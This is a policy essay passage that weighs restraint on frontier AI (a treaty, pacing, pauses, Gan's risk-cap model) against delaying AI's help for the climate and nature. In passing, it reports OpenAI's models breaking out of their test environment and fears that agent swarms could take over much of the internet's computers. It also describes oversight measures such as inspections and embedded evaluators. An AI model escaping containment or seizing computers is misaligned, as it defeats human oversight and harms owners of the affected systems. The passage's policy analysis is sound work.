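| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |
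| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI with the wrong aims | 1 in 10 |

On Ord's figures, the existential risk from everything except AI is about 9% a century, or roughly 0.1% a year. If a superintelligent AI would remove all of that risk, a year's delay is worthwhile on this count if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If the AI would remove only the natural risks, a reduction of one in a million would be enough.

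People can also reduce some of these risks without frontier AI. Astronomers have already found nearly all the asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

Engineered pandemics, the largest danger in the table apart from AI, are a harder case. A more capable AI might design a vaccine within days of an outbreak, but factories would still need to produce it and people would have to agree to take it. The same AI could also help someone make the virus, so launching it sooner would increase the danger if it reached attackers before hospitals and vaccine makers were ready to use it.

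## How much restraint, and whether rivals would undo it

Proposals for restraining frontier AI range from a two-week wait to a ban that could last decades, so they would delay AI's help for the climate and nature by very different amounts. If one company or country slows down and a rival takes its place, both the safety gained and the delay to that help may be small.

### From a ban to pressing on

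Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models and about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. People could keep using existing models. The halt would end once alignment research had a years-long record of success, which could take decades.

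Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI among the treaty's disadvantages. They accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and they point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against disasters that are far smaller and less likely.

Olle Häggström, who objected to Bostrom's gamble, wants companies to stop without waiting for a treaty. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even slowing to 50 wouldn't make the drive safe, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) concludes that Anthropic is offering to slow only to 85. If six more generations of models lead to disaster, waiting 14 days after each would delay it by only 84 days. He doesn't treat the loss of AI's benefits as a reason not to stop, presumably because people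 couldn't benefit from AI if it had wiped them out.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants an early pause followed by an international deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that pausing AI research as soon as possible would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The two countries would then negotiate a long slowdown. American companies would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. In the group's recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, action by both governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

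The group thinks most of AI's benefits would survive such a slowdown. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the world economy might still double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Such growth could both help and harm the climate, because the carbon emitted per dollar of output would have to halve every year just to keep emissions level.

Amodei's version of restraint is pacing. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for it: AI's growing part in building its successors, and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

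1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers much more, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He opposes a halt partly because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

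In November Amodei proposed writing five principles into law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The limit wouldn't apply to other uses of the model, so a chemist looking for battery materials could use it immediately.

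Sam Altman and Elon Musk have also called for pacing, and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in favour of it. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, almost all the signers want better doctors and better science from AI, but they don't want superintelligence in 2027.

At the other end of the range, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that making AI safer doesn't have to mean slowing it down. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now and build the ability to regulate competently in case it proves necessary. They think some measures reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation, so the world would not have to give up many of AI's benefits. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for similar measures, which governments would be unlikely to regret whether or not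 AI starts to improve itself quickly.

This is the most attractive position if warning signs appear early enough for governments to act on them. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Someone who thinks that incident was the warning sign could accept their strategy and still conclude it is time to regulate.

### If only one side stops

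The best-known objection to restraint is that rivals would overtake a country that slows down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that catching up would take about a year, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models and algorithms and would have less to copy if the Americans stopped.

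Companies face the same problem. Häggström complains that Amodei won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless competitors do too. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against stopping alone, while Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended doing so. The shorter wait doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

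The objection that rivals would undo a pause fits badly with the argument that AI could help save the Earth. If China would build the same AI a few months later, an American pause delays that help by only those months. If nobody else would build it, the pause delays the help for its full length, but it also delays the danger for as long. A critic therefore can't claim that the same pause would be futile and would also deprive the Earth of help for many years. Which country leads may make little difference to the atmosphere, since Chinese factories might be quick to use a better battery. But the rival could keep its inventions to itself or build a less safe AI.

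#### What makes an agreement stable

Whether two countries can both slow down depends on how dangerous each thinks racing is. Suppose each country values a shared lead at 100, sole leadership at 150, falling behind at 30 and a catastrophe at 0. If both slow down, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so each can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90. A country that races while the other keeps its word can expect 150(1 − *r*), where *r* is the risk of catastrophe when only one side races. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if *r* is below 40%.

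If both governments think the risk is higher than that, each will want to slow down as long as it can see the other doing so, and inspections may be enough. If they think it is lower, an agreement also needs penalties. If either expects the other to race whatever happens, it will probably race too. With a 50% risk when both race, racing is worth 50, while slowing down alone is worth at most 30.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the value of sole leadership matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. If sole leadership were worth only 110, cheating would be the better choice only if the risk were below about 18%.

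### Inspections, spare computing power and chips

Supporters of restraint have several replies to the objection that rivals would undo it. The first is an agreement that each side can verify. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, governments would track new AI chips from the factory and find existing ones through sales records, electricity use and inspections. Nobody could keep chips outside a monitored building if their combined computing power exceeded that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check that the chips in monitored buildings were running approved models and not training forbidden ones.

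Better algorithms would gradually make a limit on training alone ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To give the same protection after five years, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to drop by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup> = 243, to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which may be less than the weather model GraphCast needed. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. The drafters dislike this ban but see no alternative. They hope that intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers could detect violations, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

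They admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. But the US and Chinese governments do talk about AI. Amodei mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

A second reply is that the United States has a large enough lead to give some of it up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. This may let it do research 1.9 times as fast, if speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, the American company could match the Chinese company's speed with 29% of its computing power and use the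 rest for safety, security and customers.

Parrack adds that pacing may slow companies only a little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and it has warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give American companies time to protect their models, since a lead is of little use if a rival can steal it. But an American company's advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips in one project, or if export controls failed.

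The third reply is that those controls lengthen the American lead, which leaves more time for safety work. Amodei supports three bills to strengthen them (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Export controls and agreements can interfere with each other. A government that faces tighter controls has reason to doubt that an offer to slow down together is sincere, but it may also be more willing to negotiate if it can't win the race. The AI Futures Project expects domestic pacing to gain at most a year or so, but thinks international agreements could gain years and perhaps decades. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, calls joint regulation with China its linchpin.

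### A cap on danger and a deadline

Supporters of pacing often promise both to keep the danger low and to finish before a rival catches up. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a regulator can do both without knowing how well safety research works.

The model follows frontier AI from the point at which it fully automates software engineering to the point at which it beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. An AI company's computing power doubles every six months, and the company divides it among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. The danger per month is

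danger = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

where *h* is the danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger of each step towards a stronger one, *v* is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time *S* grows by about 0.69, the danger halves. Slowing down reduces *v*, but it also means living longer with each model, so it helps only if people add to *S* in the meantime or cross the later, more dangerous stages faster.

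The regulator caps the danger at about 4.9% a month for all companies together and lets no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late. Without safety research, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so the danger must be halved nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, that would take the company about 17.2 months of doing nothing but safety research. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months in all. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

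Even at 0.57, the company would have no computing power left to develop anything. Gan finds a workable plan that needs a productivity of 0.69. The company does only safety research for the first year, while its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the original path of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. It is not known whether any plan works between 0.57 and 0.69.

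| Plan | Productivity it needs | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% | 0% |
| Safety first, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| Cheapest plan if the regulator can rule out anything below the assumed productivity | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 8% in the second row is the risk if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At the assumed productivity, it would be 2%. The 13% loss looks small, even though customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, because computing power and the quality of AI grow so fast that most of the five years' value comes near the end. The plan with the smallest loss still takes away about half of the first two years' services.

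#### Judgements, not measurements

The main inputs, including the 75% risk at full speed, the 18 months of development and the year a rival would need to catch up, are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The group gave the first two "for the sake of example". To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan uses another of the group's guesses, that careful regulation could lower the risk to around 40%, and treats that regulation as a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

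Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put it at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the typical AI researcher said 5 to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10% and the cap were lowered in proportion, the plan in the second row would reduce the risk to about 0.6%. The loss of services would still be 13%, but the risk would fall by about 9 percentage points instead of 67.

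The plan also depends on early safety research protecting later models. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI advanced, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. A regulator would also have to measure the danger every month. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Westover writes for the AI Futures Project, which had described a risk cap as the ideal in August but thought it would be hard to carry out competently.

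Gan tests a rule that slows development without requiring safety work, by letting companies use only models at least 21 months old for AI research. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, because it keeps the most dangerous models running for longer before development ends. Under more hopeful assumptions, it can lower the risk by up to 36 points. A pause that moves the freed computing power into safety research lowers the risk by 21 to 68 points across ten sets of assumptions. Amodei's proposed wait is much shorter than 21 months, so its effects would be smaller, but whether it helps also depends on what companies do with the time.

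### What each schedule would delay for the Earth

Delaying frontier AI postpones only the environmental help that needs a more capable model. Lifland has estimated how long several proposals would delay an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Such an AI might be capable enough to run a whole programme of climate research. The last column of the table below uses the earlier generous assumption that AI would have ended all carbon dioxide emissions, so each year of delay adds about 0.02°C of warming.

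| Schedule | Delay to more capable AI | Use of current frontier models | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Continues | About 0.0001°C |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 4 weeks | Continues | About 0.001°C |
| 60-to-90-day wait, by law | 3.5–5 months | Continues | 0.006–0.008°C |
| American pause until China catches up | Up to about 1 year | Continues, and could grow | 0.02°C |
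| Gan's plan with safety first | 1 year | Stops for 30 months | 0.02°C |
| *AI 2040* | 10 years for superintelligence | Continues | 0.2°C |
| Treaty, if it lasted 30 years | 30 years | Continues | 0.6°C |

The figure for Anthropic's six-week delay is so small because the company's other research continues. The figure refers to the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The estimates for the two waits come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain. They assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement, not just to occasional major releases.

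Some pauses could at first increase how much AI helps the environment. The simplest proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use all their computing power for customers. Gan's scenario assumes that customers now get 45% of that power and that the value of services grows with the square root of the computing power behind them. Under those assumptions, the value of services would immediately rise by √(100/45) − 1, or about 49%. Researchers could run more climate simulations or get cheaper help with their code, though the models they used would stop improving.

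Gan's plan does the opposite. A conservation group that relied on a frontier company's model would have to go without it for two and a half years. A government that adopted such a plan could reserve a small share of computing power for such users, though this would slow safety research slightly.

The longest delay in *AI 2040* is ten years, and it applies only to superintelligence. Companies in the scenario would keep improving their models under supervision, so an invention that needed an AI somewhat better than today's could arrive much earlier. The treaty would delay such inventions for as long as it lasted, unless people made them with existing models or narrow AI.

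The treaty could also slow some of the narrow tools it is meant to spare. Its drafters want explicit exemptions for safe, specialised uses, but anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need approval and could use only approved methods. GraphCast's training may have taken about twice that. A weather centre could keep running a model of that size, but it would need permission to train a better one, and inspectors could refuse if the centre wanted to try a new kind of algorithm.
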